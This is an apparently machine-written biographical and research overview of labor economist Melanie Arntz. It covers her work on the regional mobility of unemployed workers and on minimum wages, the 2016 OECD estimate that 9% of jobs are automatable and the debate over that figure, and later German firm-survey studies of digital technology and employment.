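# Melanie Arntz: career and research on labor markets, automation and AI

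## Education, doctorate and first research at ZEW, 1999 to 2014

Melanie Arntz is a German labor economist who studies how technology changes employment, wages and inequality. Since January 2025 she has been vice director of the Institute for Employment Research (IAB) in Nuremberg and professor of labor market and occupational research at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, according to IAB's *Professor Melanie Arntz*. She became known outside her field through a 2016 working paper for the OECD, in which she, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that 9% of jobs in 21 countries were automatable, far below the estimates then in the news. By then she had been publishing for more than a decade, mainly on which workers move to find a job and which stay where they are.

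### The institutions and the posts

Arntz worked from October 2002 to 2024 at ZEW, the Leibniz Centre for European Economic Research in Mannheim. ZEW is a non-university research institute whose economists write journal articles and commissioned reports for ministries. Much of German labor economics uses records kept by the Federal Employment Agency, which pays unemployment benefits and places jobseekers. The records cover everyone in a job that carries social insurance, which excludes civil servants and the self-employed. Arntz used them in her work long before she moved to IAB, the agency's research arm in Nuremberg.

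German universities grade professorships by pay scale. The lowest grade, W1, is the junior professorship, a fixed-term post for researchers in the years after the doctorate. Junior professors teach and run their own research without first writing the second thesis traditionally expected of German professors. W2 and W3 are the senior grades and are usually permanent.

Arntz's W2 professorship at Heidelberg from 2018 followed the "Jülich model", according to ZEW's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023). Under this common arrangement, a university appoints a professor and immediately grants leave to work at a research institute, which pays the salary, while the professor keeps a small teaching load. Her present posts are also split between an institute and a university. RePEc's *Melanie Arntz*, her entry in an international register of economists, lists 90% of her affiliation at IAB and 10% at Erlangen-Nuremberg.

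### From geography to econometrics

Arntz came to economics indirectly. At Bonn she earned an undergraduate degree in economics (2001) and a full degree in geography (2002). Before finishing either, she spent a Fulbright year at the University of Minnesota in 1999/2000. An April 2026 portrait in IAB-Forum, the institute's online magazine, describes that year as the turning point. A professor on a public administration course handed her a dataset and an econometrics textbook and said, "This is Stata ...", referring to the statistics program. The portrait does not name the professor, but it was presumably Ragui Assaad, for whom Arntz worked as a research assistant on a World Bank project in May and June 2000.

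That work led to her first research topic, women's paid employment in Egypt. In her Bonn thesis, she examined what determines whether Egyptian women take wage work when they cannot travel far for it, and in 2005 she and Assaad published an article on the same problem in *World Development*. How distance constrains some people more than others remained a theme of her research for the next ten years.

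Arntz joined ZEW in October 2002 and began a doctorate. She felt she lacked theory, so she sat in on econometrics lectures at the University of Mannheim by Bernd Fitzenberger, who now heads IAB with Arntz as his deputy. Fitzenberger also coordinated the first phase of a German Research Foundation program on labor market flexibility, with ZEW as the coordination center. Arntz did her doctoral research as part of that program, in a project led by Horst Entorf. Entorf supervised her thesis at TU Darmstadt, with Joachim Möller as second supervisor. She received her doctorate in 2007 with the highest grade.

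### The thesis: who leaves a region without jobs

When a region loses jobs, some of its unemployed can move to places with more work, which reduces regional differences in unemployment. This happens quickly in the United States, but Möller estimated in 1995 that migration in Germany takes two to three years to respond to job losses. Arntz suspected that the response varied between groups of workers. Workers without qualifications move less than graduates in every rich country, but the gap is wider in Europe than in the United States, so she looked for a cause in European institutions. In her thesis, she examined whether different groups of unemployed people respond differently to poor local prospects, and whether German labor market policy explains the difference.

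Her starting point was a model of job search, which Arntz, in *The Geographical Mobility of Unemployed Workers*, set out in 2005. An unemployed person searches two labor markets at once, one local and one distant. In each, the person decides how much effort to spend and what the lowest acceptable wage is. A distant job carries a lasting cost of moving, *m*, so the lowest acceptable wage there equals the local one plus *m*. In either market, the chance of finding a job in a given period is

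*h* = *α* · *σ*(*e*) · [1 − *F*(*w*)]

Here *α* measures how readily job offers arrive, *σ*(*e*) is what search effort *e* adds, and the term in brackets is the probability that an offer beats the lowest acceptable wage *w*. If local prospects worsen, the jobseeker shifts effort to the distant market and accepts lower wages in both, so a move becomes more likely. Generous benefits have the opposite effect because they reduce the income lost by waiting, which makes the jobseeker choosier in both markets.

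To test this, Arntz used a 1% IAB sample of employees in insured jobs, which recorded each person's work history to the day and by workplace location. *Mobilitätshemmnisse heterogener Arbeitskräfte in Deutschland* (Arntz 2011), a German-language summary of the project, reported results for West German men who were unemployed at some point between 1983 and 1997. Men with an apprenticeship or a degree were 13% more likely to have found a job in another region after a year when local chances worsened relative to those elsewhere. Unqualified men showed no such increase. An earlier version of the work, from 2005, had found only "weak evidence" of a skill difference, while the 2007 thesis abstract reported that only skilled and well-paid people responded.

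Arntz and Ralf Wilke studied whether job-creation schemes and subsidized jobs keep unemployed people from moving, since a person who can enter a local program has less reason to leave. They followed unemployed West German men from 2000 to 2004 and found that a larger local supply of programs reduced moves to other regions, but only among the unmarried, and less so among low earners. The programs therefore do not explain why low earners in particular stay.

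Arntz, Wilke and Simon Lo also studied whether unemployment benefits affected mobility, using a stronger design. People entitled to longer benefits tend to have had steadier careers, so simply comparing them with people entitled to shorter benefits would not isolate the effect of the benefits. The study instead used a 1997 German reform that cut the maximum benefit period from 18 months to 12 for unemployed people aged 42 and 43, and from 22 months to 12 for those aged 44. The maximum stayed at 12 months for people aged 36 to 41. The researchers compared how job-finding changed in the two age groups, using data on half of all men in insured jobs. After the cut, skilled unmarried men became somewhat more willing to take work elsewhere, while married men mostly found local jobs faster. The cut had no significant effect on mobility among unqualified men.

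Arntz concluded from this in *The Geographic Mobility of Heterogeneous Labour in Germany* that generous benefits could be one reason why low-skilled people do not move. This is plausible, but she extrapolated it from an effect she had measured on other people. Many low earners received top-up social assistance, so a shorter benefit period barely changed their income, and the reform could not show how they would react to a real loss. In 2011 she acknowledged that the results did not fully explain the skill gap, that insecure jobs might make moving a poor investment for unqualified workers, and that nobody had tested whether the workfare programs she suggested as a possible remedy would raise mobility. The data also predate the 2005 overhaul of German benefits.

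The thesis was more balanced about mobility than its policy advice might suggest. Arntz warned that people who move away leave gaps in the informal care of children and the elderly, and that a weak region may decline further if young and qualified people leave first. This was already a concern in eastern Germany. In the last part of the thesis, Arntz found that highly skilled workers chose where to move based on regional differences in income, while less-skilled workers went where they had a better chance of finding a job.

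### Two posts in 2009, and a second look at migration

Arntz took over the mobility project from Entorf in 2008. In January 2009 she became deputy head of ZEW's labor market unit, and in the same year she became junior professor for labor markets at Heidelberg University. The project's next study, with Florian Lehmer of IAB and Gregory, then a research fellow at ZEW, revised part of the thesis's findings.

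According to the standard theory, from the American economist George Borjas and colleagues, skilled people go where skill pays best, meaning regions with unequal wages. The theory fits American data but had fitted German data poorly. In *Unequal Pay or Unequal Employment?*, a working paper of December 2011, Arntz, Gregory and Lehmer suggested that this was because central bargaining keeps German wages similar across regions, so regions differ mostly in how likely a person is to have work. They therefore treated expected income as the wage multiplied by the probability of being employed, and let both rise with skill. A region can then attract skilled people through a higher average wage or employment rate, or through a wider spread of either. A wide spread in employment means that unemployment falls mostly on the less skilled.

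They divided Germany into 27 regions and followed the flow of movers in each direction between every pair, 702 flows in all, from 1995 to 2004. The records covered men in insured jobs and contained 3.6 million moves. They measured skill by the wage predicted from a man's age, education, occupation and similar traits. On this measure, movers were well above average, with a predicted daily wage of €79.40 against €67.60 for those who stayed. The researchers then tested whether the movers in a given flow became more skilled when the gap between its two regions changed, which removes the effect of anything permanent about the pair, such as distance or scenery.

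When the destination's advantage in average days worked grew by one standard deviation, the average mover's predicted wage rose by about €2.17 a day. A wider spread of employment had a slightly smaller effect, while neither the level nor the spread of wages had a significant effect. Eastern Germany's net loss of workers to the west reached about 30,000 in 2001. A model that included employment tracked the loss of skills there much better than one with wages alone, which suggests that closing the wage gap would not be enough to stop the brain drain.

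However, average wages did matter for the most skilled fifth of workers, which is consistent with part of the thesis's earlier finding. The theory also predicts that the least skilled should avoid regions where employment is very unequal, but in the data they moved there too, though less than others did. The researchers called their framework too simple on this point. The sample required a job on June 30 of two consecutive years, so it largely misses the long-term unemployed, whose immobility had prompted the project. The journal version, *Can Regional Employment Disparities Explain the Allocation of Human Capital Across Space?* (Arntz, Gregory and Lehmer, 2014), kept the main result and drew the implication that regional gaps in employment may reinforce themselves.

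### A minimum wage for roofers

Germany had no general minimum wage in these years, but some trades had their own. Roofing introduced one in October 1997, and by 2003 the same rate applied in east and west, although western wages were about 25% higher. The minimum came to roughly equal the median roofer's wage in the east, while minimum wages across 22 OECD countries were usually 30% to 70% of the median. In the later 2000s, about half of eastern roofers earned less than the next minimum wage to take effect, compared with around 5% in the west.

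In *The Minimum Wage Affects Them All*, Aretz, Arntz and Gregory used this extreme case to study what happens to workers who already earn more than the minimum. The article appeared in 2013, but the details here come from the 2012 working paper. They had pay records for all manual workers in the roofing trade from 1995 to 2010, nearly 218,000 people, and a second dataset from the Federal Employment Agency that also covered neighboring trades. They measured whether someone who worked as a roofer in June still did so the following June.

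A common method compares workers paid below a new minimum wage with better-paid workers in the same trade, before and after the minimum is introduced. This only works if the minimum doesn't affect the better-paid workers. So Aretz and colleagues added plumbers, who had no minimum wage, and estimated what each plumber would have earned as a roofer. They could then compare roofers with similar plumbers at every wage level.

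In eastern Germany, roofers' chances of staying in the trade fell across the whole wage range. The comparison within roofing understated the damage because the supposedly unaffected group was also losing jobs. People in the industry told the researchers that firms had replaced labor with capital, which can cost well-paid roofers their jobs too. That explanation comes from interviews, not the wage records, and calls for some caution because the minimum wage raised eastern firms' total costs by only 0.3% to 0.8% on average. The outcome also doesn't capture people who left to work for themselves. One-person firms grew from 8% of roofing companies in 1995 to 23% in 2010, during a long construction slump. Still, in other trades too, a minimum wage may affect the workers used as a comparison group if they belong to the same trade.

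Arntz's early research also covered unemployment benefits, winter subsidies for construction workers, the length of maternity leave and reform of long-term care insurance. Her work on long-term care included a field experiment on personal care budgets.

Arntz had worked with Gregory since at least 2010, when they had a joint manuscript with Lehmer on migration, six years before the OECD paper. By 2015 she was also writing with Zierahn, on how European regions adjust to offshoring. When the three turned to automation, they used data on individual workers, as in the earlier studies, and again doubted that people who share a label such as "unemployed" or an occupation such as "roofer" face the same prospects.

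## The turn to automation and the 2016 OECD estimate

Arntz began working on automation in 2014, when she, Holger Bonin and Ulrich Zierahn reviewed the research on technological change and jobs for Germany's Federal Ministry of Labor and Social Affairs. A year earlier, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, had estimated that 47% of US employees worked in occupations that computers could take over, perhaps within a decade or two. Researchers elsewhere applied the US estimates for each occupation to their own countries and reported 35% for Finland and 59% for Germany.

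The ministry then commissioned a short report on what Frey and Osborne's method implied for Germany. Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn wrote it in 2015, without Arntz, and already looked at workers' tasks instead of whole occupations. The OECD wanted an international version, which became the 2016 working paper. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn worked on it from October 2015 to February 2016.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

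Frey and Osborne started with O*NET, a US database that describes what people in each occupation do, and merged its 903 occupations into 702 that matched official employment figures. At a workshop in Oxford, they asked machine learning researchers whether computer-controlled equipment could do an occupation's tasks, given enough data. They kept the 70 occupations on which the experts were most confident and labeled each one automatable or not.

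Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend these labels to the other 632 occupations. The model used nine traits, including manual dexterity, originality and social perceptiveness. These traits represented the kinds of work that engineers still found hard to automate: handling objects in untidy surroundings, creating new ideas and dealing with people. The model estimated each occupation's probability of automation, and Frey and Osborne counted anything above 70% as high risk. Most jobs had either a very high or a very low probability.

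The 47% therefore measures what is technically possible, whatever it would cost. The estimate also uses the same score for everyone in an occupation, so every American bookkeeping clerk is at 98%. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn challenged this uniform scoring in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). They cited earlier research showing that people in the same occupation often do quite different tasks, and that computers had mostly changed the mix of tasks within occupations.

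### From occupations to individual workers

For data on individuals, they used PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, which also covers what people do at work. They planned to use the American responses to estimate how tasks relate to Frey and Osborne's scores, then score workers in all 21 countries by their own tasks.

PIAAC recorded occupations only in broad groups, each covering several of the 702 occupations Frey and Osborne had scored, so a respondent could have several possible scores. The researchers copied each person's record once for every possible score and gave the copies equal weights that summed to one.

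They then ran a regression that predicted automatability, *ŷ*, from a worker's characteristics:

*ŷ* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*β*₁*x*₁ + … + *β*ₙ*x*ₙ))

The formula keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%. The *x* terms include 25 tasks, such as selling, negotiating or programming, as well as education, age, gender, income, test scores, and features of the job such as sector and firm size. The *β* terms, which the regression estimates, give the direction and strength of each influence. The researchers measured tasks as shares of working time but had to derive these shares from how often people did each task, so a form that takes five minutes every day counts as much as a daily task that takes hours.

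Next, they compared each person's possible scores, *y*, with the prediction and gave more weight to the closer ones:

*w*ⱼ = *f*(*ŷ* − *y*ⱼ) / Σ *f*(*ŷ* − *y*ₖ)

Here *f* is the standard bell curve, which is highest when the gap is zero, and the sum runs over all of the person's possible scores. They reran the regression with the new weights and recalculated the weights, repeating both steps until the weights stopped changing. Finally, they applied the American *β* values to workers in the other countries, assuming that the same work is equally automatable everywhere.

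In an invented example, a worker has possible scores of 98%, 55% and 10%. Each score gets its own copy of the worker, with a starting weight of one third. If the first regression predicts 60%, the gaps are 38, 5 and 50 points, and copies with smaller gaps get more weight. Arntz and colleagues do not state the scale they used for the scores. With scores entered as fractions, the new weights are 33%, 36% and 31%, while with percentage points the 55% copy would get almost all the weight. Either way, the worker counts in the next regression as someone with a score of about 55%, even if the person is really a bookkeeping clerk with a score of 98%.

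### Nine percent

In the United States, 9% of workers had an estimated automatability of at least 70%, the paper's definition of high risk. The average for the 21 countries was also 9%. Austria, Germany and Spain had the highest share at 12%, and Korea and Estonia the lowest at 6%. Far fewer jobs had very high or very low automatability than in Frey and Osborne's study. Average automatability ranged only from 35% to 44% across countries.

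Arntz and colleagues illustrated the difference with a separate American survey that recorded occupations in detail. Only 24% of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. The share was 4% among retail salespeople, whose risk of automation Frey and Osborne had put at 92%. These figures show that people in occupations rated at high risk did work that was hard to automate, but not that the work had to be done that way, since a shop can replace a conversation at the till with a self-service checkout.

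Differences in industries and occupations explained little of the gap between countries, and education often mattered more. Austrians did less automatable work than Americans with the same education, but Austria still had a higher share of automatable jobs because fewer Austrians were highly educated. Countries where work involved more communication, or where firms invested more in information technology, tended to have lower shares. A high share might therefore mean that a country has not yet automated what it could.

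In every country, the risk fell sharply with education and income. In the United States, 44% of workers with only lower secondary schooling had high-risk jobs, compared with 1% or less of those with at least a bachelor's degree and none of those in the top quarter of earners. This pattern partly reflects how the model was built. Education and income were among its inputs, and it was fitted to Frey and Osborne's risk scores, which tend to be low for occupations with well-educated, well-paid workers.

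### Jobs at risk and jobs lost

The authors did not want readers to treat even 9% as a forecast of job losses, and they gave three reasons.

Firms adopt technology slowly because a machine has to be cheaper than the worker it replaces, and someone has to know how to run it. Law and customers' preferences can also delay adoption. It was unclear who would be liable if a driverless car crashed, and many people prefer human carers. In a 2015 ZEW survey, only 18% of German firms knew the term "Industrie 4.0", the government's name for networked, digital manufacturing, and 4% had started or were about to start such a project.

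When a machine takes over part of a job, workers can also adapt by spending more time supervising it or doing tasks that it makes more valuable.

New technology also creates work. People have to build it, firms that use it can cut prices and sell more, and higher incomes raise demand elsewhere in the economy. The authors cited an estimate by Gregory, Anna Salomons and Zierahn that computerization had added a net 11.6 million jobs in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010.

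These arguments support the paper's claim that mass unemployment was unlikely, but they come from other studies, some of them about older technology. However, Arntz and her coauthors expected workers with little education to bear most of the burden of adjusting. They doubted that retraining would always help, since the technology seemed to be advancing faster than in the past.

Publications including the *New York Times*, *Handelsblatt* and *The Economist* covered the paper. The LSE blog post *Are the robots about to take all the jobs* nevertheless called the study "predictably underreported" because of the media's appetite for stories about the end of work. In November 2016, Arntz and her co-authors summarized the study for general readers in *A robot is coming for your job?*, published by the World Economic Forum. They conceded that a figure of nearly one in ten still sounded worrying,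 and doubted that the results applied to emerging economies, which were still catching up with older technology. Some coverage did not reflect their warning about job losses. The headline of *Good News*, an article in the American magazine *Reason* about the 2017 version of the study, said that robots would "steal" only 9% of jobs.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Frey and Osborne's estimate of 47% and the OECD paper's estimate of 9% are based on the same 70 expert labels. Arntz and colleagues attributed the gap to differences in what people in the same occupation do, but their method could have produced a low figure even without such differences.

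A regression predicts the typical score of people with certain characteristics, so its predictions vary less than the scores it is fitted to. If the survey had contained no information relevant to automatability, the model would have given every American the national average. That average is far below the 70% threshold for high risk, so the share of high-risk jobs would have dropped to zero even though no job was harder to automate. The broad occupation groups make this worse because they make the scores less precise before the regression begins.

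Richard Berriman and John Hawksworth of the consultancy PwC tested this in *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017). They first reproduced the OECD paper's results for the United States and then reran the model with three different sets of predictors. As the predictions became more accurate, the scores moved back toward the extremes and the share of high-risk jobs rose. Berriman and Hawksworth concluded that the low share was "an artefact" of the model. They then used the reweighting only to match occupations and built a separate machine learning model to predict risk. It put 38% of jobs at high risk in the United States, 35% in Germany, 30% in the United Kingdom and 21% in Japan. They agreed that looking at tasks lowers the estimate, but thought the OECD paper greatly exaggerated the effect.

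Their test also has a weakness, because they judged accuracy against Frey and Osborne's scores, which are the same for everyone in an occupation. A model that predicted those scores perfectly would reproduce the occupation-based result, regardless of what individual workers did. Greater accuracy by this measure therefore cannot show whether jobs within an occupation differ.

Later that year, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) compared the two approaches directly in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, a short article in *Economics Letters*. (Zierahn-Weilage is Zierahn's later surname.) The share of US jobs at high risk fell from 38% to 9% when they took account of the range of tasks within occupations and held everything else equal. This 38% is the occupation-based figure and is unrelated to PwC's 38%, which comes from a task-based model. The drop from 47% to 38% therefore has some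 other cause, perhaps the different survey or the broader occupation groups. In *No need for automation angst but automation policies*, Arnold, Arntz and colleagues (2018) suggested that workers specialize in different niches within their occupation that machines cannot fill, which a description of a typical worker would miss.

In another OECD paper, *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), Nedelkoska and Quintini used finer occupation codes, stayed closer to the obstacles to automation that Frey and Osborne's experts had named, and left out personal characteristics such as gender. They found 14% of jobs at high risk across the OECD, and another 32% with a risk between 50% and 70%. Their figure for the United States was 10%, close to the 9% estimated in 2016, so the earlier study's broad occupation groups and use of personal characteristics can't explain much of the American gap. The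 2018 study also relied on a regression, so the objection about squeezed scores applies to it too. The OECD (2018) summarized the study for policymakers as "one in seven jobs" that "may be lost to automation", which again blurred the difference between a job that machines could do and a job that disappears.

That April, Osborne and Frey (2018) answered both studies in *Automation and the future of work*. They objected most strongly to the personal characteristics in the 2016 model. They wrote that, by the model's logic, a woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi is less likely to be replaced by self-driving cars than a man who has driven one for decades. They were right that a driver's degree has no bearing on whether a machine can do the driving. But they went too far in denying that the approach was based on tasks, since the model included 25 tasks, many with strong effects.

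They also doubted that jobs within an occupation differ enough to matter. Cashiers and taxi drivers do much the same work everywhere, they argued, and where tasks do vary, firms can simplify them to suit machines. Farm laborers' work in 1900 varied somewhat with soil and weather, yet nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor. This is a serious objection to treating any face-to-face task as protection against automation, but the 2016 paper measured jobs as they were, not as firms might reorganize them.

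Osborne and Frey added that their own model better predicted expert labels it had not seen, but they compared it only with the 2018 OECD study. They also asked for data on how risk varies within each occupation. Frey repeated the complaint in 2020, telling the New Statesman that the OECD's researchers "don't show a single plot or figure" on it. ZEW does offer a download of the US automation potentials by occupation with the 2017 article.

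The most informative test came from Austria. In *The future of employment revisited*, Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023) collected new expert opinions instead of reusing the Oxford labels. They asked 35 machine learning specialists and company representatives whether technology would replace the characteristic tasks of common occupations "to a significant degree" within ten years. They then combined the answers with German PIAAC data, which had detailed occupation codes, and applied the results to Austrian workers.

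They first used yes-or-no labels, as Frey and Osborne had, and kept only occupations on which at least 75% of the experts agreed. This put 45% of Austrian workers at high risk. They then used the average expert opinion, which can lie anywhere between yes and no, in the same type of regression as the OECD paper. The share fell to 12%, although both versions used individual workers' tasks. When they gave everyone in an occupation the same typical tasks in the second version, the share was 20%.

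Differences between workers lowered the Austrian estimate by eight points, and the choice of model lowered it by 33. The larger effect of the model supports part of PwC's criticism but doesn't show that the high figures are right. Yes-or-no labels leave out the experts' doubts, and the predicted risks rose further when Lorenz and colleagues kept only occupations with at least 90% agreement. Frey and Osborne had also kept only the clearest cases. The Austrian researchers considered the lower shares more plausible, partly because the second model predicted unseen answers slightly better. That comparison is imperfect because one model predicted a consensus and the other an average.

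Studies using other data also tend to support the low figures. Pouliakas's *Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market* (2018) used a different survey with detailed job descriptions and put about 14% of EU workers at very high risk. An IAB study that classified tasks directly, without the Oxford labels, estimated 15% for Germany. Still, the Austrian results make it hard to treat 9% as a measurement of how many jobs machines could do. It is more certain that jobs within an occupation differ and that ignoring this raises the estimate.

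### What the experts could not know

The Oxford experts judged which jobs could be automated with the technology of their time, and the OECD paper used their judgments. In its model, the jobs of people who spent more time programming or writing articles were much less automatable. Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, can now automate cognitive and creative tasks, and programmers and database architects are among those most affected, according to OECD findings reported in heise online's *Generative AI is changing jobs that were previously thought to be secure*. Better data on workers' tasks cannot correct for this, because the experts' judgments are out of date.

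The OECD's more recent AI Capability Gap Index, described in InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026), compares the demands of about 900 occupations with the performance of current AI systems in nine capabilities. Many clerical and administrative workers are already highly exposed. Frey and Osborne had expected this for office work, while Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn had expected in their OECD paper that contact with other people would protect many bookkeeping clerks.

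No newer figure can simply replace the 9%. The 14% estimate from 2018 is still the closest in method. In 2023 the OECD estimated that 27% of jobs were in occupations at high risk from all automation technologies, including AI, and PACE (2026), a document of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, still cites that share. Unlike the 9%, it counts whole occupations. The OECD used employment data from 2019 and placed an occupation in the top category if it relied on more than 25 of 100 skills and abilities that experts considered easy to automate, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. The rise from 9% to 27% therefore doesn't measure how much more of people's work can now be automated.

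## From possible automation to measured change, 2016 to 2024

In June 2016, a few weeks after newspapers reported on the OECD paper, Arntz became acting head of ZEW's research unit on labor markets and social insurance. She led it until August 2018. That October she took up the W2 professorship in labor markets at Heidelberg, where she had been a junior professor until 2017. The Leibniz Association, to which ZEW belongs, supported the new post with €600,000 over five years through its program for women professors, according to her ZEW CV. At ZEW she also began coordinating research on digitalization and structural change.

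By then her research had data on German firms across the whole economy, showing how much of the new technology they had bought and how their workforces had changed afterwards. No earlier dataset had shown this, and the 9% estimate had described only what machines could do.

### What firms had bought

Between March and May 2016, ZEW and IAB interviewed managers at 2,032 German establishments by telephone for the first wave of their "Working World 4.0" survey. The sample included manufacturing and service establishments of all sizes in eastern and western Germany. About 31.5% of those contacted took part, according to *De-Routinization in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Arntz, Genz and colleagues, 2024), a later study of the same data.

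The managers divided their equipment into three levels and estimated each level's share in 2016, five years earlier and five years ahead. In production, the lowest level is machinery people operate directly, such as a drill or a truck. The middle level is industrial robots and computer-controlled machine tools, and the top level is systems that largely run themselves. In offices and services, the levels run from telephones and photocopiers, through computers and electronic tills, to cloud computing, online platforms and software for analyzing large datasets. The researchers called the top level "4.0 technology".

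Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2018), in *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit* ("Digitalization and the Future of Work"), gave these average shares across establishments:

| Equipment | 2011 | 2016 | 2021 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production: operated by hand | 85.9% | 83.1% | 78.8% |
| Production: computer-controlled | 10.4% | 11.9% | 13.3% |
| Production: self-controlling (4.0) | 3.7% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
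| Office: without computers | 50.5% | 42.8% | 34.5% |
| Office: computer-supported | 43.8% | 49.4% | 52.1% |
| Office: largely automatic (4.0) | 5.8% | 7.8% | 13.4% |

About half of establishments used some 4.0 technology, including 18% that considered it central to their business. Another 31% had not yet looked into such technology. The newest technology had reached many firms but made up little of their equipment. The averages give equal weight to a small workshop and a car plant, so they don't measure the country's total stock of machinery. The top level was also broad, covering online shops as well as smart factories.

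The 711 establishments that had invested in 4.0 technology since 2011 already differed from the others in that year. They had 18 employees on average, compared with 9 at the others, and paid about €81 a day instead of €72. Routine workers made up 40% of their staff, compared with 50% at the others. Their equipment was also more modern to begin with, so the gap between establishments was widening.

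Managers whose firms used 4.0 technology were more likely to expect it to raise productivity, while those at other firms were more likely to see it as an economic risk. Arntz and her coauthors took this as a sign that the second group lacked information. But many of the firms without the technology were small producers, and some of their managers may have judged correctly that it had less to offer them.

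### Jobs lost and jobs created

The survey provided the data for the 2018 report, which the Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded. A firm that automates may need fewer workers, but it may also win customers from competitors and buy machines from a company that then hires more workers. A study of individual firms misses these wider effects, so Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn built a model of the German economy with 13 sectors and five occupational groups: analytical, interactive, routine cognitive, routine manual and non-routine manual.

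The central equation gives the number of workers, *N*, that sector *i* needs from occupational group *j*:

ln *N*ᵢⱼ = ln *Y*ᵢ − *η* ln *w*ᵢⱼ + (*η* − 1) Σ *α*ⱼₖ ln *C*ᵢₖ + *β*ⱼ + *β*ᵢ

*Y* is the sector's output, *w* is the group's wage relative to the sector average, and *C* is the sector's stock of each technology level *k*. The two *β* terms capture fixed differences between occupations and sectors. *η* measures how easily firms can replace one group's work with another's. The researchers estimated the key term, *α*, from the data instead of deciding in advance which jobs machines replace. As long as *η* is below 1, more of a technology reduces the need for the group if *α* is positive and increases it if *α* is negative.

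In the model, technology also affects employment through output. This channel includes the job-creating effects listed in the OECD paper: building the equipment, lower prices and higher incomes. Rising demand for labor then pushes up wages, which slows hiring, although workers who switch into growing fields limit the wage increase.

For 1995 to 2011, the researchers had no survey data on equipment and relied on the usual assumption that computers replace routine work. On this basis, computerization raised employment by 0.18% a year, while total employment grew by 0.41% a year.

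For 2011 to 2016, Arntz and her coauthors could use survey data. New equipment replaced labor equivalent to 5% of employment, but higher demand for products more than made up for this, leaving a net gain of about 1%. Replacement alone would have raised the unemployment rate by 4.5 percentage points, but with all effects included, the rate fell by 0.9 points.

These results support the 2016 argument that automation need not cause mass unemployment, but the net gain is small and uncertain. Employment grew by about 8.5% in the years up to 2014, mostly for reasons other than new technology. At a given level of output, neither the oldest nor the newest technology had a statistically significant effect on total employment, and the labor-saving effect of the middle level of technology was only weakly significant. The employment data ended in 2014, so the researchers had to apply relationships from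 the first three years to investment over all five.

The differences between groups were larger. Technology reduced employment in construction by 4.9% over the five years, while the sector that gained most grew by 4.0%. Technology raised wages by 6.0% in analytical occupations. Jobs and pay grew most in the best-paid parts of the labor market, and the middle did slightly worse than the bottom, so inequality increased.

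Technology lowered wages only in routine cognitive occupations, such as bookkeeping and clerical work. These workers are often in the middle of the pay scale, whereas in 2016 the same authors had worried most about people with little education. The result also weakens their earlier argument that contact with other people protects many clerks.

Surprisingly, the newest technology, 4.0, initially increased the need for workers, particularly in analytical and interactive jobs, because firms had to install it and learn to use it. It also raised costs, which reduced sales. The researchers thought this phase would pass and that the technology might later replace workers, as robots and computers had. They expected higher sales to make up for the losses again, but their evidence on this is mixed. In the model, 1% more middle-level equipment raised overall employment, but firms' actual investment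 in such equipment between 2011 and 2016 slightly reduced it.

Arntz and her coauthors then used firms' investment plans to simulate 2016 to 2021. In the main scenario, technology raised employment by 1.8% and wages by 3.5%. Analytical occupations grew by 8.5%, while routine cognitive occupations shrank by 3.8%. The employment gain was 1.4% if firms repeated the investment of the previous five years, and 1.6% if the share of 4.0 technology grew a fifth faster than planned.

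The simulations considered only technology, so they were not forecasts. They also assumed that the split of income between wages and profits doesn't affect demand for products. The researchers acknowledged that gains might be smaller if less of the new income reached workers. A 2016 projection by Wolter and colleagues, which the report discusses, focused on machines replacing people and found a loss of 60,000 jobs by 2030, or 0.14%. In both models, the net effect is small and the shifts between occupations are much larger.

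The pandemic soon disrupted the plans behind the main scenario. IAB's list of Arntz's publications includes a 2023 brief reporting that the crisis had widened the digital gap between establishments and a 2024 brief reporting lower investment in 4.0 technology. The expected shares for 2021 were therefore probably too high.

### Which firms moved away from routine work

The share of German workers in routine jobs fell between 2011 and 2016. In the 2024 paper, Arntz and colleagues asked whether firms that adopted the newest technology were responsible. They linked the surveyed firms to the social security records of everyone who had worked there, about 318,000 people. They compared firms that had not invested, firms that had mainly bought older digital technology such as computers and robots, and "frontier adopters", which had mainly invested in technology like AI, augmented reality, smart factories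 or cloud computing.

Routine jobs' share of employment fell most among frontier adopters as a group, followed by firms that bought older digital technology. However, the average frontier adopter slightly increased its share of routine workers, although the increase was not statistically significant. The group's decline therefore does not appear to come from the typical frontier adopter replacing its routine workers with machines.

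An invented example shows how both can be true. One firm with 1,000 workers cuts its routine share from 50% to 40%, while nine firms with 10 workers each raise theirs from 50% to 52%. The average firm's routine share rises by 0.8 points. But across all 1,090 workers, the share falls by 9 points because almost everyone works at the large firm.

The researchers found that larger frontier adopters moved away from routine work faster, and that frontier adopters with relatively few routine workers at the start grew faster than the others. This difference in growth lowers the overall share of routine jobs even if no firm changes its mix of workers.

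The larger firms seemed to differ in how their managers saw changing skill needs and training. IZA, the Bonn institute that published the paper, concluded in its summary that replacing routine work depends on having the right skills, either from the start or through training. This is plausible, but the study did not test what happens when a firm trains its workers. It broke down the changes that accompanied investment, and firms that chose to invest may have differed in other ways too. Access to fast internet, for example, was an important predictor of which firms bought frontier technology instead of older digital technology.

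The study also missed changes within occupations, which matters for the 2016 argument about differences within them. It classified each occupation by its main type of task, so a clerk who gave up filing to advise customers still counted as a routine worker. It could show that routine occupations were shrinking, but not how many people had adapted without leaving them. It also provides little evidence about recent AI, because the data end in 2016 and the frontier group included firms that had mainly invested in cloud computing.

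However, the researchers also concluded that faster adoption would probably speed up the decline of routine jobs and widen the differences between firms. Even if total employment holds up, the prospects of a worker in a routine job may depend heavily on the employer.

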